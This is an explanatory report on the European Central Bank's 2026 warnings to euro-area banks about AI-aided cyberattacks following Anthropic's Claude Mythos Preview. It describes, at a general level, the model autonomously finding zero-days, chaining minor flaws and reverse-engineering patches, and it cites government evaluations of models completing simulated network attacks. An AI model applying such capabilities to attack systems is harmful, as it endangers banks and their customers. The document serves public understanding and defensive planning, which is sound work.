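# The European Central Bank's 2026 warning to banks about cyberattacks aided by Claude Mythos Preview

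## Background: euro-area bank supervision and Claude Mythos Preview

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, and since November 2014 it has also supervised their largest banks. In May 2026 it warned those banks that a new kind of AI model could help attackers find and exploit flaws in banking software faster than banks repair them. Claude Mythos Preview prompted the warning. Anthropic, an American AI company, had announced the model on 7 April but decided not to release it to the public, and euro-area banks could not use it. Some people concluded that banks had to act at once, with or without access to the model. Others thought that Europe needed access to it, or that the evidence did not yet justify the alarm.

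### Who supervises the banks

The ECB shares bank supervision with national authorities in the 21 euro countries, and EU countries outside the euro can choose to join. The ECB directly supervises "significant" banks, which hold around 85% of the banking assets in the participating countries. According to the ECB's *Frequently asked questions*, a bank is significant if its assets exceed €30 billion or if it is among the three biggest in its country. It can also qualify through its importance to the economy, its cross-border business or direct aid from the euro area's rescue funds. There were about 111 significant banks in May 2026, according to press reports, and 109 on 1 September, according to the ECB, with total assets of roughly €29.5 trillion. National authorities supervise around 2,000 smaller banks, though the ECB can take over supervision of any of them at any time.

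Each significant institution has its own Joint Supervisory Team, made up of staff from the ECB and the national supervisors. According to the ECB's *Joint Supervisory Teams* page, the team's coordinator works at the ECB, generally comes from a different country than the bank, and leaves the post after three to five years. The team proposes on-site inspections and carries out the yearly Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), in which the ECB scores the bank and sets bank-specific requirements, such as extra capital. If the ECB wants to know how quickly a bank installs security updates, this team would normally ask.

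The Supervisory Board oversees the teams and meets every three weeks. Claudia Buch chairs it. The vice-chair, Frank Elderson, also belongs to the ECB's Executive Board, the six people who run the central bank from day to day. The other members are four more ECB representatives and the national supervisors, according to the ECB's *Supervisory Board* page. The Board drafts decisions, and the Governing Council, the ECB's highest body, adopts them under a "non-objection procedure", which means a draft goes through unless the Council objects. The Council consists of the Executive Board and the governors of the euro area's national central banks. A governor who makes a public call about Mythos therefore has a seat on the Council but does not direct the supervision of banks, whereas Buch and Elderson speak as supervisors.

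The law also forbids the ECB from disclosing information about individual banks, so it publishes mostly averages and general findings about banks' cyber defences, which do not show outsiders which banks are weak.

### Binding law and supervisory expectations

The main EU law in this area is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. As a regulation, it binds banks directly, without the need for national laws. A bank must have a framework for managing its technology risks, test its systems regularly and report major incidents to the authorities. For some banks, the testing includes "threat-led penetration testing", in which skilled testers imitate a real attacker and try to break in. A bank must also control the risks from outside providers on which its systems depend, such as cloud or software companies. DORA also lets European authorities oversee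 the most critical providers. This oversight began in January 2026, but banks must still monitor their own suppliers.

The ECB's supervisory expectations are not legally binding, as Elderson explained in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), an interview of 13 May. Binding obligations come from EU regulations, or from directives once member states have written them into national law. The ECB's guides contain expectations, which explain how the ECB interprets and applies the law, and some guides add examples of good practice, which are not binding either. A bank can adopt none of the good practices in a guide and still comply fully, provided it has other arrangements that suit its own risks better.

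Banks had complained that the guides sometimes shaped supervisory outcomes as if they were law. Elderson replied that an expectation is only a "starting point for our dialogue with banks", and that the ECB was training its staff to treat it that way. Banks probably still find it hard to tell expectations from legal requirements, because the team that conducts the dialogue with a bank also carries out the review that produces its score.

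In the same ECB interview, Elderson said that banks must fix even minor software flaws right away. An interview cannot create a legal duty, and he also said that each bank's response should be tailored to its own risks and in line with DORA. The ECB followed up with a letter to bank chief executives in July.

### An older worry

In November 2025, five months before Anthropic's announcement, the ECB published *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025), which made operational resilience and sound IT one of two priorities for the next three years. The ECB chose this priority because reports of significant cyber incidents had doubled in recent years, and operational risk and IT risk had the worst average scores in the SREP. Supervisors also kept finding the same weaknesses in banks' cybersecurity strategies, incident handling and control of outside providers. Banks relied heavily on a handful of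 these providers, many of them based outside the EU.

The ECB had already planned two campaigns of on-site inspections, one on cybersecurity and one on third-party risk, as well as penetration tests and a study of what would happen if a major cloud provider failed. It also planned to review how banks manage changes to their IT systems, because such changes are often the main cause of unplanned outages. The later demand for faster repairs is in tension with that concern, since installing a security update is itself a change to an IT system.

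The document's passage on cyber threats mentioned AI, but mainly as something banks might introduce into their own systems without thinking enough about security. The warnings of May 2026 were about attackers using AI. The ECB (2026) still included operational resilience in its priorities for 2027-29, which it presented in November.

### Five security terms and one bank

Suppose a bank lets customers apply for a mortgage online and upload their payslips. It opens the files with a component that it and many other banks get from an outside software maker. The component does not properly check what is inside a file before processing it. This mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. It may go unnoticed for years.

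The flaw is a *zero-day* as long as the maker of the component is unaware of it. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) explains that the name refers to the zero days the developers have had to deal with the flaw. Because no repair exists yet, the bank can only limit the damage in advance, for instance by isolating the machine that opens payslips from important systems.

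An attacker who learns of the flaw still needs a way to use it. For example, the attacker might build a file that looks like a payslip but makes the bank's server obey the attacker's commands. Such a file is called an *exploit*. Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, pointed out in a June 2026 review of the evidence on Mythos that an attacker needs both. Many real flaws never lead to a working exploit.

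Control of the payslip server would be bad for the mortgage applicants, but it does not yet give the attacker any money. Suppose that an administrator once left a password on that server, and that the bank's payment system accepts instructions from any machine on the internal network that presents the password. Neither lapse looks urgent on its own, but an attacker who uses the three flaws in sequence can get from a mortgage form to the payment system. Such a sequence is called an *exploit chain*. Banks have typically repaired minor flaws more slowly than serious ones, which is reasonable if an attacker needs a team of experts to combine them, but much less so if software can do it.

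Finally the maker learns of the flaw, corrects the component and sends every customer an update, called a *patch*, which the bank tests and installs. But a skilled person can compare the old and new versions to work out what the flaw was, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch. A bank that is slow to install it may well be in more danger in the week after the patch appears than in the week before. Security researchers call a flaw that is known but not yet widely patched an "N-day".

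### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model, built for programming and reasoning rather than specifically for hacking. In its announcement of 7 April 2026, *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that AI models could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

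The announcement gave three examples, which the software's makers had already patched. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the third example, the model combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

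*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers got such results. They put a program and its source code in a sealed-off computing environment and told the model, in effect, to "please find a security vulnerability". The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report, almost always without further human help. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening to find a way into a system and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is perhaps the most worrying detail for a bank, because it means that many people who aren't security experts could become attackers. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, compared with two for the previous model.

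Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they said also make the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, other developers' models will probably gain the same ability once they are good enough at programming, whether or not the developers intend it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

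Outsiders could check only part of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of them so that it could later prove what it had already found. An early outside test, the British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found an improvement over earlier models.

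### Why Anthropic held the model back, and what Project Glasswing was for

The model's skill at developing exploits was a major reason Anthropic decided not to release it generally. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had been most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and then combine those blocks into a complete attack. The company also lacked safeguards that could reliably detect and block the most dangerous output, and it planned to develop them on a less risky model first.

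Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as they believe happened with fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until something breaks. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. The transition "may be tumultuous", they wrote, and attackers could have the advantage for a while if AI companies released such models carelessly.

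Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software before similar models became widely available. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. The launch partners were mostly large technology and security companies, and the only bank was JPMorganChase of the United States.

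A bank outside the Glasswing programme could still benefit indirectly. Euro-area banks run much of the same software as everyone else, and when a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in it, the banks receive the fix as a patch. They then have to install it quickly, probably along with many others. But nobody in Glasswing was looking for flaws in the programs these banks had written for themselves.

### The models of June 2026

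On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two later models with similar names, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a restricted group. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems screen for requests about cybersecurity and some other sensitive subjects and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave the Glasswing participants Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price.

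The ECB's warnings in May were therefore about Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had no model of that strength on general sale at the time. By the time of the July letter, it was selling one with safeguards. Anthropic calls all these models "Mythos-class". The term is more useful if it covers any company's models with a comparable ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities, because it matters little to a bank under attack which company trained the attacker's model.

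## The ECB's warnings and the meeting of 26 May 2026

The US Treasury called banks together over Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. The ECB held its own meeting seven weeks later. Officials confirmed on the record that both meetings took place and described their general subject. Most other details, such as who attended, come from unnamed sources, and some news stories claimed more than officials had confirmed.

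### The American meeting of 7 April

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks at the Treasury in Washington. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Bloomberg listed the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those called. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend.

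Those details came from anonymous sources. Some of them also told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was about the whole financial system. They stressed that the meeting had nothing to do with the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk.

Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, officially confirmed the meeting in an interview with Fox News. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that the bankers were in town for other meetings that day and that Bessent "brought them over to the Treasury". His account is compatible with that of an urgent summons, though it sounds more casual. Bloomberg also reported that many of the executives had come to Washington for a meeting of their lobby group, the Financial Services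 Forum, and that the Treasury meeting was arranged at short notice.

Hassett added that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic gave a different reason for holding it back. A source told Reuters that the company had briefed senior US officials and important companies before the launch, which would explain how the Treasury could discuss the model with banks on the day of the announcement.

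Officials from Canada's finance ministry and central bank then met bank executives on 10 April. A ministry spokesperson confirmed that they discussed Anthropic's model.

### Escrivá's speech of 9 May

As governor of the Bank of Spain, José Luis Escrivá sits on the ECB's Governing Council. On 9 May he gave the closing remarks at a two-day economic forum on Spain and Latin America in Roda de Berà, near Tarragona. The published text (Escrivá, 2026, *Capital flows, exchange rates, and geopolitics*) is four pages long.

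Escrivá spoke mostly about other subjects. He began with governments that use trade and finance to put pressure on one another. He argued that tariffs do more damage through financial markets than through trade itself, and that a country is vulnerable where someone else controls something it cannot easily replace. Turning to technology, he said that recent developments in AI "force us to reassess the robustness of our financial infrastructure and our cybersecurity". He said nothing more about AI and did not mention Mythos or Anthropic. He then discussed payments, private stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value) and the trust that central banks provide, and ended with Latin America's progress on inflation.

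He also did not say who should do the reassessing, and he gave banks no instructions. The "us" in the sentence presumably included central banks, since he had introduced the speech as a discussion of how central banks should understand a changing world.

The press turned this into a demand on bankers. PYMNTS's *ECB Governor Sounds Warnings on AI and Stablecoins* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report, opened by saying that an ECB official wanted bankers to test their infrastructure for threats from AI. The article then quoted Escrivá's sentence correctly, but that sentence mentioned neither bankers nor tests. The next paragraph was about the fears that Mythos had caused, which made it easy to assume that Escrivá had been talking about Mythos too. He may well have had it in mind, a month after Anthropic's announcement. The headline was also misleading about his position, because the ECB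 has a president and no "governor".

He is a member of the Governing Council, but his speech is weak evidence of an ECB warning because it was about something else and mentioned AI in only one sentence. The Bank of Spain's paper on technological disruption in cyber security is a much better guide to his institution's views on the subject.

### Talks with the industry and the interview of 13 May

ECB staff had already discussed the new models with the industry on 12 May, at an online roundtable with the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for large banks. AFME refers to the roundtable in *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter it sent on 26 May to Maria Julve, the ECB's head of non-financial risk.

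In the letter, AFME welcomed the ECB's offer to consider short-term regulatory relief, which would let banks assign more specialists to urgent repairs. It also asked the ECB to delay inspections and penetration tests and to cancel a questionnaire on IT risk. As a lobby group, AFME has an interest in describing the offer generously, but the ECB did postpone the questionnaire in July. Press coverage in May was almost entirely about the pressure on banks and did not mention that the ECB was also discussing relief.

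Elderson gave banks the first detailed public warning the next day, 13 May, in an interview with the ECB's *Supervision Newsletter*. The ECB gave the interview a title about market fragmentation, and most of it covered simpler supervision, capital requirements and the lack of a single European banking market. Only the last of its eight questions was about Mythos. In his answer, Elderson called Mythos a "game-changer in cybersecurity" and told banks to act even though they did not have it.

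Reuters reported only this last answer. Its story, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried as *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks*, was accurate but somewhat misleading about how much of the interview concerned AI. This matters less than it did with Escrivá, because Elderson is a supervisor, he named the model, and he was addressing banks. The question also came from the ECB's own newsletter, so the ECB presumably wanted to comment on the subject.

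Elderson said in the interview that supervisors were "actively engaging with other authorities and the financial industry" to get an overview of cybersecurity across the banking system, but he did not mention a meeting.

### How the press announced the meeting

On Sunday 24 May the Financial Times reported that the ECB would hold a meeting with banks two days later. Other outlets soon picked up the story, but their headlines differed in tone. Bloomberg's *ECB Convenes Banks to Fix Flaws Exposed by AI Models, FT Says* (2026) appeared the same evening. Il Sole 24 Ore's *ECB convenes European banks to tackle cyber threat by Claude Mythos* also used "convenes", while FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks* was more dramatic. All three relied on the Financial Times, so they count as one source for the plan.

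Elderson had given the newspaper an interview. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's account of his words, he wanted to hear the banks' own assessments, get them to share their experiences, and stress how urgent the matter was. The ECB also meant to encourage US banks that had the model to share their findings with European banks, according to FStech's summary of the report.

The meeting of 26 May looks more like one step in a series of contacts than an emergency session. ECB staff had met AFME two weeks earlier, and Canepa reported for Reuters on 27 May that the ECB had been questioning banks about their preparedness for weeks. "Urgent" is still a fair word for the subject. Elderson had used it himself on 13 May, and he told the Financial Times that the clock was ticking.

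"Summons" is harder to defend because it suggests that the ECB ordered bank leaders to appear, and none of the accounts contains evidence of an order. The participants also included trade associations and public bodies, which the ECB does not supervise and could hardly have summoned. Still, a bank probably hesitates to decline an invitation from the institution that scores it every year, so the distinction may matter less in practice.

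### The meeting itself

The meeting took place online on Tuesday 26 May. The fullest account is an AFP story published by Free Malaysia Today, *ECB hosts online meeting on AI cybersecurity challenge*. Elderson organised the meeting, and a source told AFP it brought together "more than 300 participants from industry, the public sector and representative associations". They were to share experiences and information and discuss common problems. The source said the meeting should support "the preparation of action plans", and that the exchanges would continue.

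AFP described its source as familiar with the agenda, so the account is better evidence of what the ECB intended than of what people said at the meeting. It includes no remarks from the meeting. The quotations from Elderson in the same story come from the interview of 13 May, although readers could mistake them for his words to the banks.

More than 300 people joined the online meeting, or about three for each of the 111 or so significant banks. Associations and public bodies also attended, so the average per bank must have been lower. FStech's headline said "bank leaders", but AFP did not report whether the banks sent chief executives, heads of security or someone else. A group that large cannot have had much of a confidential discussion about any one bank's weaknesses. The earlier meeting in Washington, which AFP reasonably cited as an example of official concern, had little in common with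 this one beyond its subject. It put a handful of chief executives in the same building as the treasury secretary and the head of the central bank.

Two ECB officials later confirmed parts of this on the record. On 27 May Luis de Guindos, the ECB's outgoing vice-president, told reporters that an American bank with access to Mythos had given a presentation at the meeting, according to Canepa. So at least one US bank did share something, though de Guindos did not name it. JPMorgan is an obvious guess, since it was the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners and the ECB supervises its European subsidiary. But Reuters had reported by mid-May that several large US banks had the model, so it could have been another.

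Elderson (2026) gave the other confirmation in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, a speech in Zurich on 3 June. He said that "last week we brought together supervised banks" to discuss what the new models meant for their resilience and what they should do in practice. He mentioned only banks, whereas AFP's source had described a wider group. The two descriptions do not conflict, because he was talking about the ECB's work with banks and had no particular reason to list the other guests. He also said that the next step would be a letter to the banks' chief executives, and that the aim was to create a sense of urgency rather than alarm.

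### What the press added afterwards

De Guindos's main message on 27 May was that banks, including small ones, had to invest more in cybersecurity, and that this need would last. He also acknowledged that the authorities "have to understand much better the potential implications of these new models."

CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks* gave a much harsher account. It reported that the ECB had concluded a "weeks-long inspection" of banks and found their preparedness inadequate, and that de Guindos had declared at the meeting that they were broadly not ready. Canepa's report has de Guindos talking to reporters the day after the meeting, and it contains no such verdict. In banking supervision, an on-site inspection is a formal procedure that ends in written findings, and neither de Guindos nor Elderson mentioned one that covered AI across all the banks. Elderson did say a week later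 that preparedness was still weak, but only at "some banks".

The reports disagree more seriously about what the ECB did on Wednesday 27 May. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* reported that the ECB issued a formal follow-up statement that day, and that banks had until the end of 2026 to show they were ready. If so, the ECB went from discussing the issue to setting a deadline within a day.

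The Next Web's report of an ECB statement with an end-2026 deadline is probably a mistake. The ECB does not appear to have published any such statement, and Canepa's report from the same day has only the remarks by de Guindos. In his speech of 3 June, Elderson presented the letter to chief executives as the next step and did not mention a statement or a deadline, which would be odd if the ECB had issued both a week earlier. Buch (2026) sent the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, on 7 July and asked the banks to submit action plans by 31 October. The Next Web may have had a source for the end-2026 date, but it did not name one.

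*ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026), published in American Banker on 29 May, described the ECB as the latest authority to act on AI and cyber risk, "even as U.S. regulators set no formal expectations". The headline fairly summarises what Elderson had been telling banks. The contrast with the United States is weaker than it looks, because the ECB had by then given interviews and held a meeting but had not published any formal expectations about the new models either. On 7 May the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, had called on them to counter AI-enabled attacks with measures such as timely patching, as PYMNTS reported. The ECB went further only with the July letter.

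The accounts also differed on who had access to the model. AFP wrote that Anthropic had given access only to American companies and government agencies, and Elderson likewise spoke of organisations in the United States. FStech wrote that most participants in Project Glasswing were American, which is the safer description because Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model in April.

### What the ECB did not publish

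The ECB does not appear to have published an agenda, a list of participants, minutes or a summary of the meeting of 26 May. The only official accounts are the sentence in Elderson's speech and what de Guindos told reporters. Buch did not describe the meeting in the July letter. She came closest to mentioning it when she wrote that the ECB might organise "additional industry events or workshops".

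The ECB does publish such records for some meetings. On 24 February 2026 its banking supervisors met the Market Contact Group, a panel of analysts, investors and rating agencies that discusses the outlook for the banking sector as a whole. The ECB (2026) published a three-page summary of that meeting, and its *List of participants* (2026) gives the name and employer of everyone who attended. But banks that discuss their defences have more reason for secrecy, because a published account of the flaws that worried them would help attackers.

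Supervisors also withhold details of much more routine contacts. Finantsinspektsioon, Estonia's financial supervisor, publishes the calendar of its member on the ECB's Supervisory Board. *Calendar of Kerstin Pilt as Member of the SSM Supervisory Board* (2026) leaves out the names of the banks she met and the topics they discussed, for confidentiality. In its letter, AFME asked the ECB to tell banks directly rather than publicly if supervisors were going to be more flexible, for example about banks taking services offline to install patches. It feared that a public announcement could undermine confidence in the financial system.

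So the silence is normal and is not a sign that anything alarming happened at the meeting. De Guindos confirmed that an American bank gave a presentation, but he did not say what was in it, which was what mattered most to banks without the model. The bank may have shared details of particular flaws that others could fix, or it may have offered only general advice.

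## The ECB's case: act now, even without the model

Frank Elderson said that banks had to strengthen their defences faster, even though they could not use Claude Mythos Preview. He said so in the ECB's newsletter on 13 May, in the Financial Times on 24 May and in a speech in Zurich on 3 June. His reasons changed somewhat over those three weeks, and the later ones are arguably better.

### The argument of 13 May

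Elderson's answer about Mythos, the last in a long interview, takes up only a few paragraphs, but it contains a complete argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Mythos is far better than earlier tools at finding and exploiting software flaws.
2. Other people, including criminals, will probably have the same ability soon.
3. More capable models will follow.
4. Euro-area banks cannot use Mythos to find their own flaws first.
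5. So these banks must act now, and their lack of access makes it more urgent.

Elderson supported the first premise in the ECB interview by listing three advances. Mythos could find and exploit flaws on its own, at a speed and scale far beyond earlier tools. It could quickly combine seemingly minor flaws into a serious attack, which had previously taken a team of experts several days. It could also work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, cutting the time needed for an attack from weeks to hours or less.

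If searching is that cheap, attackers can examine obscure programs that nobody bothered with before. Banks also run a greater risk when they put off fixing minor flaws or take weeks to apply a patch.

Elderson said it was uncertain how long these abilities would take to spread, but that the period was "likely short, maybe even very short". He gave no number of months. His third premise was that more capable models would follow. A bank that repaired every flaw Mythos could find would still have to face the next model, so it had to become faster at repairs in general.

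He did not explain why lack of access makes action more urgent, but he was presumably thinking that a bank with Mythos can find its flaws before an attacker with a similar model does. On the day of the interview, Burger and Becker (2026) reported for Reuters that large US banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had flagged, and that Japan's three largest banks would probably get access in about two weeks. Euro-area banks had no such head start and had to make up for it in other ways.

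This last step relies on Elderson's unstated assumption that banks can do a lot of useful work without the model. If they couldn't, lack of access would make their situation worse without making action more worthwhile.

### What he asked banks to do

Elderson wanted banks to use the AI tools they already had to search harder for flaws, even minor ones. He also wanted them to treat minor flaws as urgent rather than leave them for longer update cycles.

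His other two requests went beyond banks' own systems. He asked banks to update their plans on the assumption that severe disruptions had become more likely, because attackers might hit infrastructure that banks rely on. He also asked them to learn from others, such as the EU and national cybersecurity authorities, including CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions. He thought the shifting priorities of banks with access to Mythos could be informative too. If a US bank suddenly hurries to replace one kind of system, for example, other banks can guess where the model found a flaw even if the US bank never describes it, but only if the US bank lets them see the change.

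The request about minor flaws is the most demanding, and it fits awkwardly with his statement in the same answer that banks' actions should be "risk-based", which normally means that some repairs wait. The bank with the payslip server shows why he might want both. An attacker needed three lapses to get from the mortgage form to the payment system, so fixing any one of them would have stopped the attack. The bank could have removed the forgotten password, for example, even if it never learned of the flaw in the file-opening component. But a real bank may have thousands of minor flaws and no good way to tell which of them an attacker could combine, and in that case fixing all of them quickly is the cautious choice.

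Acting now is also expensive, and Banco de España (2026) observed that faster reactions to vulnerabilities create new uncertainty about the technical quality of the fixes.

### The later versions

In the Financial Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws*, Elderson more modestly said that the cybersecurity issues the ECB had been raising with banks for years were "all still valid", but that progress in AI meant banks had to deal with them faster. He still called the technology game-changing, but the claim about old issues is much easier to defend. If the work was already overdue, a bank loses fairly little by doing it sooner, even if Mythos turns out to be less dangerous than feared.

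On 13 May he had spoken of hours "or even faster", but now he said that an attacker could work out the flaw behind a big software provider's patch "maybe in 30 minutes". He said banks therefore had to install patches much faster than was normal in the market. He repeated that lack of access was no excuse, because malicious actors might have the technology soon.

Elderson made the case most fully in his Zurich speech, at a Goldman Sachs conference. This time the whole speech was about operational resilience, meaning a bank's ability to keep its services running through a disruption. He pointed out that a bank can have plenty of capital and still be unable to operate. In 2023 a ransomware attack hit the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. It disrupted the settlement of trades in US government bonds, and the bank reportedly had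 to send a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick.

He chose his words about AI more carefully than in May. He said tools like Mythos "appear to be" significantly more advanced in the same three ways and can "help" reverse-engineer patches, but he did not mention hours or minutes. He also acknowledged that no cyberattack had yet threatened the survival of a major bank, which he attributed to years of preparation by banks and supervisors.

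He also argued that banks' investment in security had raised the "price of admission" for attackers, many of whom had turned to less well-prepared sectors instead. The new models would lower that price, possibly by orders of magnitude, and far more people could then afford a sophisticated attack. This is probably the best version of the ECB's case, because it doesn't depend on Mythos being exceptional. It requires only that attacks become cheaper faster than defences improve, whichever company's model is responsible.

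In Zurich he also described the new models as a strategic problem for the whole bank, and called on management bodies to take responsibility for it and commit the resources it required. A head of security can ask for more staff to install patches, but usually can't decide to replace an old system or take a service offline for a night. The promised letter was to go to chief executives for the same reason.

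Elderson admitted that small and medium-sized banks might struggle to find the IT budgets that large banks have, but he said this was no reason for inaction either. He said that bank profits were strong, so there was money to invest, and that the ECB would point out good practices, which he thought could particularly help smaller banks with simpler systems. In the ECB's *Fireside chat* (2026) on 8 September, he said that investment in cyber resilience is costly and that scale can make it easier, as part of his argument for a more integrated European banking market in which banks could merge across borders. He may well be right in the long run, but a small bank could hardly find a merger partner in time to defend itself in 2026.

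### Can banks repair flaws they cannot see?

The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws* raised the main objection, that the ECB was telling European banks to fix the flaws even though they were not allowed to use the most powerful tool for finding them.

The US banks' experience supports this. They were presumably looking for weaknesses before April, and Mythos still flagged scores of them. Euro-area banks probably have similar weaknesses but no list of them. Fernando Pérez-Cruz of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, wrote in *A Mythos moment?* that it is essential for organisations to quickly adopt the most advanced AI models to review their code and fix flaws. He added that the medium-term effect on systemic risk depends partly on who has access to the most advanced tools.

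The ECB's reply is that banks can do much of the work without the model. The bank in the payslip example needs an inventory of which programs run on which machines, so that it knows when a patch for the file-opening component applies to it. It then needs to test and install that patch quickly. It can also delete old passwords and limit which machines can send instructions to the payment system. It can do all of this without knowing about any zero-days, and the last two measures also limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

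Banks also know about many of their weaknesses already. Experts told S&P Global in May that banks were exposed because many of them still relied on fragmented IT systems, some of them decades old. Banks can tell that their systems are old without Mythos, but replacing them takes years, so this is a poor example of a weakness they could fix quickly.

The ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test is a better example. It covered 109 banks, 28 of which went through a more thorough assessment of how they would respond to a severe attack and recover from it. Elderson said in Zurich that banks had since dealt with almost three-quarters of the findings. He presented this as good news, and it is progress, but more than a quarter of the findings were still open about two years later. He didn't say how serious those were. The banks concerned had been told what was wrong, so they can't blame the delay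 on lack of access to a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

The reply is weaker for programs a bank has written itself. The bank has to search those for flaws on its own, so the quality of its tools matters a great deal.

However, the "existing AI tools" that Elderson mentioned were better than the debate about access suggested. On 30 April, two weeks before his first interview, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. No model before Mythos had completed it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview on 68.6%. These tasks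 test separate skills, such as analysing a program without its source code. With gaps this small, the two models look about equal.

On the day of Elderson's interview, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the OpenAI model was generally available. He also linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that he considered just as good, provided the user gave it more help.

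So a euro-area bank could probably buy something close to what Anthropic was withholding. Elderson did not mention GPT-5.5 in either interview or in Zurich, although it would have strengthened his case for using existing tools. But AISI measured how well the models attack test systems, which isn't the same as reviewing a bank's own code. The public versions of such models also come with safeguards, which may block legitimate security work, and a bank may not want to send its source code to an outside company. In Zurich Elderson said that more than 85% of the banks under European supervision used AI, but that figure covers AI used for any purpose, not just to look for flaws.

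Access to Mythos would still have helped, especially with banks' own programs. But a bank that waited for it would have put off a lot of work it could already do.

### Forecasts and what happened

Elderson was right that euro-area banks lacked access to the model at the time. His claims about the three advances concerned a model that the ECB could not try, so he had to rely on what others had published. Most of that came from Anthropic, though the AI Security Institute's April test pointed the same way. Elderson signaled the uncertainty by introducing his claims with "on the basis of our current understanding".

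The short period and the further models were forecasts. Elderson's forecast about the period is hard to check because he named no date, but others gave estimates at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic expected adversaries to replicate the ability within six to twelve months, or between October 2026 and April 2027 counting from the announcement. It also reported that Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, gave defenders only three to five months from May.

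Whether the period was short depends on what counts as access. If it means that the public can buy a comparable model from another company, the period lasted about three weeks, from 7 April to the end of the month, and was over before Elderson warned that it might be short. But OpenAI can monitor users of its model, block suspicious requests and close accounts. Banks have more to fear once attackers can download a comparable model and run it on their own machines, where no company can stop them.

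Downloadable models, called open-weight models, were a few months behind. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them with the best closed models. The strongest one it tested, GLM-5.2 from June, performed about as well as a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 in simulated networks. That lag of four to seven months was down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned against assuming this, because the jump in April had been unusually large and open models might not repeat it.

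The test also gave some support to Elderson's point about the cost of mounting an attack. A full run through the simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it resembled. However, GLM-5.2 did not complete the attack, getting stuck about a third of the way through.

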